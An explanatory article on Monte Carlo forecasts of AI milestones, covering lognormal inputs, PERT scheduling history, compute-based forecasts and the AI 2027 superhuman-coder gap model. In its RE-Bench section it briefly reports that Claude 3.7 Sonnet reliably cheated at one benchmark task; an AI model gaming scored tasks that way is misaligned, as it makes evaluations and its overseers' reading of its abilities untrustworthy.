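# Monte Carlo forecasts of AI milestones from chains of capability gaps: methods and sensitivity to assumptions

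## Lognormal inputs, 80 percent intervals and Monte Carlo runs

A Monte Carlo forecast of an AI milestone simulates progress toward a stated level of AI ability thousands of times, with randomly drawn inputs, to estimate when AI will reach it. The method suits milestones that need several further advances, none of which anyone can date with much confidence. The forecaster lists the gaps, meaning the separate stretches of progress that remain, and gives each one a probability distribution for how long it will take. In each simulation, a computer draws a length of time for every gap and calculates the arrival date those lengths imply. If half of the simulated dates fall before 2030 and a tenth fall after 2045, the median forecast is 2030 and the 90th percentile is 2045.

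The best-documented case is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, the scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It estimates when a leading AI company will first have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two models is a chain of capability gaps. Lifland revised that model in May 2025, and a new model replaced it that December.

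### From two numbers to a distribution

The input for each gap is usually a pair of numbers. For example, the cost and speed gap in the 2025 forecast separates an AI that codes as well as the company's engineers, at human cost and pace, from a workforce of AI agents 30 times as numerous as the engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times faster. Lifland's 80 percent interval for this gap was 1 to 48 months of progress at the 2024 pace. He put an 80 percent chance on the gap being within that range, a 10 percent chance on its being shorter and a 10 percent chance on its being longer. Lifland and Jurkovic abbreviate the interval as "80% CI", the usual shorthand for a confidence interval, but it is Lifland's judgement and was not computed from a sample. Intervals based on judgement may not contain the true value 80 percent of the time.

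Two percentiles do not determine a distribution until the forecaster also picks a shape. For nearly all their gaps Lifland and Jurkovic picked the lognormal. A quantity $X$ is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve lie 1.2816 standard deviations either side of its centre, so for an interval $[a, b]$

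$$\ln a = \mu - 1.2816\,\sigma, \qquad \ln b = \mu + 1.2816\,\sigma.$$

Adding the two equations gives $\mu$, and subtracting them gives $\sigma$:

$$\text{median} = e^{\mu} = \sqrt{ab}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln(b/a)}{2.563}, \qquad \text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

The median is therefore the geometric mean of the two bounds, and the spread depends only on their ratio. Once a forecaster chooses $a$ and $b$, the rest of the distribution is fixed, including the far tail.

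For the cost-and-speed gap, the median is $\sqrt{1 \times 48} = 6.9$ months, the figure Lifland and Jurkovic give beside the interval. The ratio of the bounds is 48, so $\sigma = 3.871/2.563 = 1.51$. The mean is $6.9 \times e^{1.14}$, or about 22 months, more than three times the median.

In each run, the computer draws a number $z$ from a standard normal distribution and sets the gap to $6.9 \times e^{1.51z}$ months. A draw of −1 gives a gap of a month and a half, a draw of 0.5 gives 15 months, and a draw of 2 gives nearly 12 years. A single gap doesn't require simulation, because the formulas already give every percentile exactly. Simulation becomes useful when the forecaster lets the pace of progress change along the way or adds several gaps together, since a sum of lognormals has no simple formula.

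### Why this shape, and what comes with it

A lognormal distribution suits lengths of time because it gives no probability to negative values. This matters when intervals are this wide. A normal distribution with the same 80 percent interval of 1 to 48 months would put about 9 percent of its probability on the gap taking less than zero months.

The lognormal also has a theoretical justification. Suppose the length of a gap is the product of several uncertain factors. The amount of work might be double what the forecaster thinks, each experiment might take half as long, and the team might be a third less productive. The logarithm of the length is then the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution, which makes the length itself approximately lognormal. This argument holds where the factors are numerous and independent, but it only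 loosely justifies the lognormal for a gap estimated from a few data points and a good deal of intuition. Convenience is probably as important a reason for using it, since most people can say "at least a month, at most four years" about a problem they know, but few could sketch a probability density for it.

A drawback of the lognormal is that it is symmetric in ratios, and real uncertainty may not be. Here the upper bound is 6.9 times the median and the lower bound is the median divided by 6.9. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example of asymmetric uncertainty from measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and where Cotra works, estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. The 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 hours, which is the estimate divided by 2.3,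 to 66 hours, which is 5.5 times the estimate. No lognormal with a median of 12 hours has those bounds. If a forecaster had the same estimate and interval for a gap but entered only the two bounds, the resulting lognormal would have a median of 19 hours.

A lognormal also gives no probability to a gap never closing, because every draw is a finite number. With the interval of 1 to 48 months, the chance that the gap takes more than 50 years is roughly 1 in 600. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the current approach to AI cannot cross the gap has to add that possibility by hand, for instance by marking 5 percent of the runs as failures. Lifland and Jurkovic excluded some obstacles by assumption, including wars, pandemics and deliberate slowdowns. They also gave a separate all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts the models' results by judgement.

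The upper bound deserves particular suspicion because the whole right tail depends on it and the forecaster has the least evidence about it. The table shows the effect of raising Lifland's upper bound from 48 months to 96 while keeping the lower bound fixed.

| Property of the gap | Interval 1 to 48 months | Interval 1 to 96 months |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 1.51 | 1.78 |
| Mode | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |
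| Median | 6.9 months | 9.8 months |
| Mean | 22 months | 48 months |
| 99th percentile | 19 years | 51 years |

Doubling the upper bound from 48 to 96 months raises the median by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or 41 percent, but it more than doubles the mean and nearly triples the 99th percentile. Probably few forecasters could justify choosing 48 months over 96 for a capability that nobody has built yet. That choice affects the median fairly little but largely determines the far tail.

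### Percentiles, median, mode and mean

The $p$th percentile of a simulation is the value that $p$ percent of the runs fall below, and the median is the 50th. Forecasters report different percentiles, so anyone comparing two published ranges has to check which ones they use. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the length of the software tasks, measured in human working time, that the best AI would complete about half the time by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th about 40. The range from 15 to 40 hours contains 60 percent of the probability, so it is narrower than an 80 percent interval for the same forecast. A lognormal fits the three numbers well, since the geometric mean of 15 and 40 is 24.5, and its 80 percent interval would run from about 12 to 52 hours.

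The median, the mean and the mode (the most likely value, where the curve peaks) coincide in a bell curve, but in a lognormal the mode is always lowest and the mean highest. The mode is $e^{\mu - \sigma^2}$, which for the cost-and-speed gap is 0.7 months, below the lower bound of Lifland's interval. The most likely value is one he considered improbably quick, because a lognormal this wide concentrates its density near zero and spreads the rest thinly over years. Raising the upper bound to 96 months expresses a more pessimistic view, yet it moves the mode earlier, as the table shows.

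The mean has the opposite problem. In this example, the longest tenth of the draws accounts for 59 percent of the mean, and more than three quarters of all draws fall below it. An "expected" gap of 22 months is correct as an average but a poor description of what the forecaster expects to happen. The median avoids both problems, and it also carries over when gaps are converted to dates. If a longer gap always means a later date, the run with the median gap is also the run with the median date, however complicated the conversion. This is not generally true of the mean. These are good reasons to follow the usual practice of publishing a median and an 80 percent interval.

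The difference between mode and median matters for interpreting the year in AI 2027's title. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that essentially everyone on the team regarded 2027 as close to the modal year for the automation of human work. It was also lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but his median had moved later by publication. A forecast with a long right tail commonly has a median later than its mode, so someone can think both that 2027 is the most likely single year and that the milestone will probably arrive after it.

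### Sampling error

A simulation with a finite number of runs gives slightly different percentiles each time. This sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. The typical error in the median of a lognormal, as a fraction of that median, is about $1.25\,\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of runs. With 100 runs, the cost-and-speed median would typically be off by 19 percent, or 1.3 months. With 10,000 runs, it would be off by about 2 percent, or roughly four days. Percentiles further out are noisier because fewer runs land near them. At 10,000 runs, the 90th percentile of 48 months has a typical error of a little over a month.

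A modern computer does 10,000 runs of a model like this almost instantly, so sampling error is rarely a concern. More runs reduce only that error. Moving the upper bound from 48 to 96 months shifts the median by 2.9 months, about twenty times the sampling error at 10,000 runs, and a million runs would only estimate the shifted median more precisely. More runs also can't correct for a gap that the forecaster left off the list. A smooth histogram of simulated dates is evidence that the computer did enough draws, but not that the inputs were good.

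### METR's time horizon

Time horizons rest on far more data than the other inputs to these forecasts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks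 of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so its doubling time summarises the trend. In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) put the doubling time of the 50 percent horizon at 196 days over the whole period. For models since 2023 alone, it shortened its estimate from 165 days to 131. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update that draws on The Information, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and a horizon of about a work week for recent models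 such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that pace the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold at 196 days per doubling.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The newer set includes much longer tasks, but according to Faisal most of their human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the human times treated as uncertain, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is tolerable for a forecast, because a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at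 the current pace. A more serious problem is that equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

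To turn a horizon into a waiting time, a forecaster counts the doublings between the present horizon and the one the milestone requires, then multiplies by the doubling time. The required horizon is itself a guess and can be very uncertain. For the superhuman coder, Lifland put it at 10 years of human work on an extended version of METR's tasks, with an 80 percent interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. The mean of that lognormal is more than 10,000 years, which is not a useful summary. But the interval spans just under 14 doublings, so its ends are about five years apart if each doubling takes a steady 4.5 months, the median doubling time in the April 2025 forecast.

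## Simulating uncertain schedules before 2025

The practice of estimating a milestone's date by adding up uncertain stretches of work comes from project management. In January 1958 a team working for the U.S. Navy began looking for a better way to schedule Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Most of the work was research that nobody had done before, so the planners, like AI forecasters, had little past experience to base a schedule on. The team developed PERT (Program Evaluation Research Task). *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) presented it to a wider audience.

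### Chained tasks and PERT

PERT represents a project as a network of tasks, some of which can't start until others finish. For each task, an interviewer asks an engineer for three times. The U.S. Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) describes the optimistic time as one the engineer has practically no hope of beating. The likely time is the most probable one, and the pessimistic time is one that perhaps one in a hundred similar tasks would need. The engineer leaves out "acts of God", which covered wrecks, unusual strikes and the failure of any research that all the experts had expected to succeed. From the optimistic time $o$, the likely time $m$ and the pessimistic time $p$, PERT calculates

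$$\text{mean} = \frac{o + 4m + p}{6}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{p - o}{6}.$$

The team expected tasks to take longer than the likely time more often than they took less, so it didn't use the likely time itself. In many of the estimates it had collected, the likely time was closer to the optimistic end. The formula for the mean approximates the mean of a beta distribution, a flexible curve with fixed ends, and the team admitted that it had chosen this curve by intuition. The formula for the standard deviation is a rule of thumb that doesn't fit well with the instructions to the engineers. On a bell curve, the 1st and 99th percentiles are 4.65 standard deviations apart, so dividing the distance between them by six would understate the standard deviation by more than a fifth.

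PERT then adds the means along every path through the network. The path with the largest total is the critical path, and its total is the expected length of the project. PERT adds the variances (the squared standard deviations) along the same path to get the uncertainty in that length.

Adding up the most likely duration of each task can underestimate how long a project will take. Suppose a device requires three tasks in sequence, and an engineer estimates that each will take at least 2 months, most likely 4, and at most 12. The most likely durations add up to 12 months. But each task could run eight months over its most likely duration and only two months under, so its mean is $(2 + 16 + 12)/6 = 5$ months and the expected total is 15. If the tasks are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 2.9 months, and the chance of finishing within 12 months is about 15 percent.

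Adding medians also underestimates the median total when the distributions have long right tails. If two independent gaps are each lognormal with a median of 6.9 months, like the cost-and-speed gap in the AI 2027 forecast, their medians add up to 14 months. The median of the total is about 21 months, because one very long gap can make the total long.

Parallel paths make the error worse. Suppose a second team must finish three tasks of its own, with the same estimates, before the device works. PERT gives 15 months for each team and therefore 15 months for the project, but the project ends only when the slower team finishes. Each team has a roughly even chance of finishing within 15 months, so the chance that both do is about one in four. On average, the project takes 16.6 months.

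### Simulating the network

The Navy team knew about this bias. It calculated that if two parallel tasks were each expected to take a year, with a standard deviation of a month, finishing both would take about 12.5 months on average. It guessed that PERT's dates for Polaris might be a couple of months too early. An exact correction was difficult because paths in a real network share tasks, which makes their lengths correlated. The team kept the simpler calculation, partly because a single critical path was useful to managers.

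Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, avoided this difficulty by simulation. His program drew a length for every task, found the longest path, and repeated this 10,000 times. Shared tasks are not a problem because each run uses the same drawn length for a task on every path that includes it. In his simplest test, every path had a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, so PERT would give 10 regardless of the number of paths. The simulated mean was 10.55 with two parallel paths, 10.86 with three, 11.24 with five and 11.65 with ten. Clearly shorter paths had little effect. Adding a path with a mean of 8 to one with a mean of 10 raised the expected finish by only 0.04.

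Simulation also showed which tasks were likely to cause delay. Van Slyke counted how often each task was on the longest path and called the resulting fraction its criticality index. In one network, the task with the highest index, 0.72, wasn't on PERT's critical path, so a manager who watched only that path would have overlooked it.

His results also show how much the shape of a distribution can affect a forecast. For a small example network, PERT gave a mean of 66 and the simulation gave 67, using beta distributions for the tasks. When he replaced these with triangular distributions, keeping the same three estimates, the simulated mean rose to 71.7. With uniform distributions, which make every length between the two extremes equally likely, it was 77.6. Changing the shape therefore raised the mean by 5 to 11 units, while correcting for parallel paths had raised it by one. The same tasks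 had high criticality indices in all three cases, so the simulation was more reliable for identifying the tasks likely to delay the project than for predicting dates.

MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, separated the errors in individual tasks from those that arise when PERT combines them. Task errors come from the assumed beta distribution, the two formulas and the engineer's imprecise estimates. According to Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, MacCrimmon and Ryavec found that PERT's assumptions could put the project's mean off by 33 percent and its standard deviation by 17 percent in extreme cases, but that the errors would be below 5 or 10 percent in realistic cases.

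That verdict is too mild for some projects. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project with several parallel paths of similar length and large variance. PERT made the manager's chances of finishing on time look very good when they were very poor. Even so, simulation was slow to replace PERT, which still dominated the textbooks when Sullivan and Hayya wrote. The main reason was simulation's cost. On the IBM 7090 that Van Slyke used, 10,000 runs of a 200-task network took about 20 minutes with triangular distributions.

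A list of AI capability gaps is a simpler network than Polaris's, since it usually has only one path. That removes the parallel-path bias, but only if the gaps come one after another. If AI companies can work on several at once, the total time is closer to the time for the longest gap than to the sum, and a model that adds the gaps together will give too late a date.

### Forecasting AI from compute

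The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s had no list of tasks. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when anyone could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Her main formula was

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

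Here $F$ is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience. Cotra centred her distribution for $F$ on about $10^{16}$ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. $H$ is the effective horizon length, roughly the number of seconds of experience in one training example, which is different from METR's time horizon. The last term is the number of examples, which rises with $P$, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model. The constants $K$ and $\alpha$ came from evidence on how training data grows with model size.

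Cotra called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered values from one second to several years plausible, and the median requirement rose from about $10^{31}$ FLOP for short horizons to $10^{38}$ for long ones. Three of her six hypotheses, or anchors, assumed short, medium and long horizons. The other three were based on the size of the human genome, the computation in a human lifetime and the computation in all of evolution. She combined the six into one weighted distribution and reserved 10 percent of the weight in case all of them were far too low.

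To turn the requirement into a date, she projected how much computation the largest training run could use in each year. This depended on the price of computing and on how much companies would spend. She also projected algorithmic progress, the improvements in software that let a given amount of computation achieve more. In outline,

$$\Pr(\text{affordable by year } t) = \Pr\big(R \le C(t) \times A(t)\big),$$

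where $R$ is the requirement with 2020 algorithms, $C(t)$ is the affordable computation and $A(t)$ is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. The product $C(t) \times A(t)$ is effective compute, training compute adjusted for better software. Only $R$ had a probability distribution. $C$ and $A$ were single projections, although Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions.

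The model's output was a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's own median was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022.

Alexander, also a co-author of AI 2027, returned to the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in computing prices fairly well. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she expected to improve efficiency by about 30 percent a year. More recent estimates are 200 percent, a tripling every year. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI. She had warned that she spent less time on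 this input than on any other main part of the model.

With a few smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold the model had assumed. If growth is constant, a trillionfold increase, roughly what the model required, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by 1.8 years at the slower rate, and the seven orders of magnitude between short and long horizons shift it by more than 12, so Cotra had good reason to worry about $H$. The model's range included the uncertainty about $H$ but left out most of the uncertainty about growth.

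Before the newer data came in, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had already objected that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values, rather than distributions, for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Alexander agrees that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast in early 2026. Wider distributions would have raised that probability, but the median would have moved only if Cotra had also centred them on faster progress.

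### The gap between 20 and 100 percent automation

In 2023 Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, extended her approach to include AI speeding up its own development. His model splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and assumes AI takes them over gradually as effective compute grows. One uncertain input is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all the tasks. Another is the gap, the ratio of that amount to the amount needed for an AI that can do 20 percent of them.

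How long that takes depends on a feedback loop. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and produces better software, which raises effective compute and allows AI to take over still more tasks. A 10,000-fold gap would take about seven years to cross at a steady 3.6-fold growth per year, but growth in the model accelerates along the way, so the model has to calculate progress step by step. Davidson also sampled the parameters at random over many runs to get distributions of dates and of takeoff length, which is the time between 20 and 100 percent automation.

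The width of the gap largely determines how long the takeoff lasts, but a wider gap can both slow the takeoff and make full automation arrive earlier. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap means that 20 percent automation takes less compute and so comes earlier. AI then starts speeding up research sooner, which brings full automation forward. In a chain of gaps that starts from today's AI, as in the AI 2027 forecast, widening a gap always delays the finish.

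The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model gave a date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the settings he chose. Astral Codex Ten gives his median as 2043. The two figures are compatible if the first came from a single run at his central settings and the second from the sampled runs, since a single run at best guesses can easily give an earlier date than the median of many runs.

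Davidson had also expected slower growth in compute and algorithms than actually occurred. With newer data, the AI Futures Project put the model's median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and a recalculation by John Crox, cited by Alexander, gave 2030. GATE, a related model from the research group Epoch AI, gave 2034 with its median parameters. Changing a few growth rates moved Davidson's date by about a decade without changing the model's structure. The newer data correct the growth rates but provide much less information about the width of the gap, which nobody could measure while AI was still near the start of it.

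The requirement for full automation was also still a guess based on the human brain. By 2025, the AI Futures Project thought the trend in AI's benchmark performance was better evidence of how far AI had to go.

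## April 2025: a list of gaps between a benchmark and a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR had given to human experts and AIs. The tasks resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies, such as writing scripts to train models, and a program scores each attempt. Their benchmarks-and-gaps model first estimates when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to get from there to a superhuman coder. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed separate estimates.

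Lifland and Jurkovic used five of RE-Bench's seven tasks. They dropped one because an agent with many attempts could do well on it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI on the benchmark, reliably cheated at it. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly the average they expected from the best human. Lifland's 80 percent interval for the date of saturation was September 2025 to January 2031. He set it by judgement after looking at a curve through past scores, which became a point of dispute in June. Jurkovic's interval was much narrower and ended in November 2026.

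They didn't expect an AI at this level to replace an engineer. It would still need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks, although it might sometimes work alone for hours. A good RE-Bench solution changes only about 250 lines of code, and the agent can check its score at any time. Most projects at an AI company are larger and harder to check.

### The seven gaps

The paper that introduced RE-Bench listed four ways its tasks differ from real AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic added one gap for specialization, one for cost and speed, and a final one for anything they had overlooked. They gave each gap a milestone that keeps the previous milestone's requirements and adds another. They measured the distance between milestones in 2024-months, or months of progress at the 2024 pace, so a gap takes fewer calendar months if progress speeds up.

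| Gap | What its milestone adds | Lifland: median (80 percent interval) | Jurkovic: median | FutureSearch: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long software projects with clear instructions and tests, changing up to 10,000 lines of code, at human cost and speed | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Changes of more than 20,000 lines, in files totalling more than 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
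| Feedback loops | No ready-made tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects whose codebases interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The exact projects that leading AI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as human engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
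| Other | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |

The time-horizon gap is the only one that Lifland and Jurkovic simulated from other inputs. Lifland's median time horizon at saturation was 2.7 hours, for tasks the AI completes 80 percent of the time. His interval for the horizon required at the first milestone was 8 to 1,000 hours, with a median of 89. That median is just over two working weeks, although the milestone's description includes tasks of about a month. Going from 2.7 hours to 89 takes five doublings. His median doubling time was 3 months, so at a steady pace they would take 15 months, close to the simulated median of 18. The simulation also lets the doubling time change.

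Lifland entered the other six gaps directly as lognormals. For engineering complexity, he used a rough rule that the amount of code in METR's tasks grows in proportion to their length. He judged the larger codebase equivalent to a fourfold increase in code, or two doublings. At 3 months per doubling, that gives 6 months. He halved this to 3 months because he expected AI to improve faster on code size if the tasks weren't also getting harder in other ways. He then multiplied and divided the 3 months by six to get an interval of 0.5 to 18 months.

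titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, found an inconsistency in this estimate. In one version of the growth curve, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The doubling time is already 3 months at saturation, so it should be much shorter by the time AI reaches the engineering gap. titotal, a physicist who writes under that pseudonym, counted eight further doublings and put it at 1.2 months. That count seems to treat a month as about 720 hours, whereas Lifland's months contain 160 hours of work. Five or six doublings would be nearer, with a doubling time of about 1.7 months. Lifland's own recipe would then give a gap of 1.7 months instead of 3. The criticism is correct, but it matters little when Lifland's seven medians add up to more than 42 months.

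The estimates for the smaller gaps had even less support. Lifland thought an AI that could handle large codebases and very long tasks would already have most of the skills needed for parallel projects. He justified his estimate for specialization only by saying that it "feels a little harder than parallel projects."

Without the time-horizon gap, Jurkovic's medians add up to 17 months, Lifland's to 24.5 and FutureSearch's to 62. FutureSearch had the shortest time-horizon gap, so its slower forecast came entirely from the later gaps. Its forecasters doubted that a few data points could support such short estimates for engineering complexity. They also thought AI companies might have to generate artificial training data for very large software projects, which could be very difficult.

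### Two intervals built from little data

The feedback-loops gap exists because RE-Bench makes trial and error unusually easy. An agent can try many solutions, score them all and submit the best. Lifland first guessed that removing this help would add 1 to 18 months. He thought this covered only 5 to 50 percent of the distance to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by a factor of 2 to 10. He then multiplied the result by 0.1 to 0.5, because an AI that had crossed the earlier gaps would already have learned to cope with a good deal of poor feedback. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the three ranges. The result was 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed roughly right to him.

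The 10 in the second step is probably a slip. If a step covers 5 percent of a distance, the whole distance is 20 times as long. Treating the three ranges as 80 percent intervals of independent lognormals, the medians multiply:

$$\sqrt{1 \times 18} \times \sqrt{2 \times 20} \times \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.5} = 4.24 \times 6.32 \times 0.224 = 6.0 \text{ months}.$$

The variances of the logarithms add, which gives an interval of 0.8 to 45 months, the same as the published one. A factor of 2 to 10 would have given 0.7 to 27 months. So the published interval follows from Lifland's reasoning, but all three ranges were guesses.

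Jurkovic used METR's comparison of messier and tidier tasks, since messiness partly reflects poor feedback. On tasks of less than an hour, the best AI did no better on the messier ones than AI had done on the tidier ones 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was 7 months. He also estimated that repeated attempts were worth 4 to 8 months of progress on RE-Bench. He thought this might be a third of the whole gap, which would make the gap 12 to 24 months. He expected AI to have closed about half of it by then, leaving 6 to 12 months, but his median was 3 months, partly because he thought training on easily checked tasks might carry over well to others. FutureSearch's forecasters expected AIs to have trouble with the shifting, often unwritten goals of dozens of people in a company, and their median was 18.3 months. The medians of the three sets of forecasters differed by as much as a factor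 of six, apparently because there was little evidence to go on.

The estimate for cost and speed had better data behind it. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance on various benchmarks was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. A comparison of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RE-Bench suggested a tenfold fall in four months, or 1,000-fold a year, though Lifland thought that jump was unusually large. He calculated that costs would fall 30-fold in 0.35 to 1.5 years if they fell between 10-fold and 10,000-fold a year. In Epoch AI's data, however, a 30-fold fall in cost came with only about a twofold gain in speed. To allow for this, he widened the range to 0.2 to 3 years, then to 0.1 to 4 years "for good measure," which gives the interval of 1 to 48 months.

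In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a correction. A superhuman coder needs 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies, but Lifland had reasoned about speed and cost. The corrected method converts everything into copies working in parallel, and treats an agent that works 10 times faster as worth 100 copies. A 30-fold gain in speed is then worth 900 copies, and with 30 times as many agents the required increase is 27,000-fold. If the RE-Bench trend was a tenfold gain in speed every four months, it was a 100-fold gain in equivalent copies, or a millionfold a year. Epoch AI's trend, with 15 times the copies and twice the speed in nine months, works out at $15 \times 2^2 = 60$-fold per nine months. The time needed is

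$$\frac{\ln 27{,}000}{\ln 10^6} = 0.74 \text{ years} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\ln 27{,}000}{\tfrac{12}{9}\ln 60} = 1.87 \text{ years}.$$

These are 9 and 22 months, both longer than the original median of 6.9 months but well inside the original interval. Lifland's extra widening of the interval was enough to cover his mistake, but his median was still too low according to his own data. Replacing that median with the geometric mean of the two results, 14 months, would raise the sum of his six medians from 24.5 months to about 32.

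### Adding the gaps together

titotal also took 24.5 months as the length of this part of the chain, while suspecting that sampling from lognormals might change the figure. It does, because the medians of skewed distributions, unlike their means, don't generally add up. The means of Lifland's six lognormals come to 68 months, of which feedback loops and cost and speed contribute 42.

The median of the total depends on whether the gaps tend to be long or short together. With perfect correlation, every gap in a run falls at the same percentile of its own distribution, so each percentile of the total is the sum of the gaps' values at that percentile. The median total is then 24.5 months, the 10th percentile is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 4.3 months, and the 90th is 18 + 45 + 4 + 6 + 48 + 30 = 151 months.

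If the gaps are independent, the median is much higher. A feedback-loops gap at its 90th percentile takes 39 months longer than the median, while one at its 10th percentile is only about 5 months shorter, and the chance that all six gaps are below their medians is 1 in 64.

Lifland and Jurkovic chose something in between. In each run, their program draws one number per gap from a multivariate normal distribution, a set of bell curves that can vary together, with a correlation of 0.7. It converts each number to a percentile and looks up that percentile in the distribution for the gap. For the lognormal gaps, this is equivalent to

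$$z_i = \sqrt{0.7}\,c + \sqrt{0.3}\,e_i, \qquad \text{gap}_i = m_i\,e^{\sigma_i z_i},$$

where $m_i$ is the median of gap $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is its spread. The program would draw $c$ once per run and a separate $e_i$ for each gap, all from standard normal distributions. The shared number $c$ represents how hard AI progress is in general, and $e_i$ represents what is peculiar to one gap. If $c$ is −1 and every $e_i$ is zero, each gap falls at its 20th percentile and the total is 8 months. If $c$ is 1, the total is 80.

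The table compares the three cases for Lifland's six gaps. The row for perfect correlation is exact, and the other two are approximations.

| Correlation | Median total | 80 percent interval | Chance of a year or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 months | 4 to 151 months | 30 percent |
| 0.7 | about 30 months | about 6 to 150 months | about 23 percent |
| 0 | a little over 40 months | about 17 to 135 months | under 5 percent |

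The mean is 68 months in every row. Correlation makes early arrival much more likely, because a short total requires nearly all the gaps to be short. It has much less effect on the 90th percentile, because one very long gap can make the total long by itself. A forecaster who used the same six intervals but sampled the gaps independently would have nearly ruled out crossing all six within a year.

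Some positive correlation is easy to defend. Lifland explained why on AXRP, using the period before full coding automation and the period from there to superintelligence. Much of the uncertainty about both is about how much capability AI companies get from a given amount of computing power and research. If coding automation arrives within a year, it must have needed relatively little of either, which suggests that the next period will need less too. The same argument applies to the gaps within the chain.

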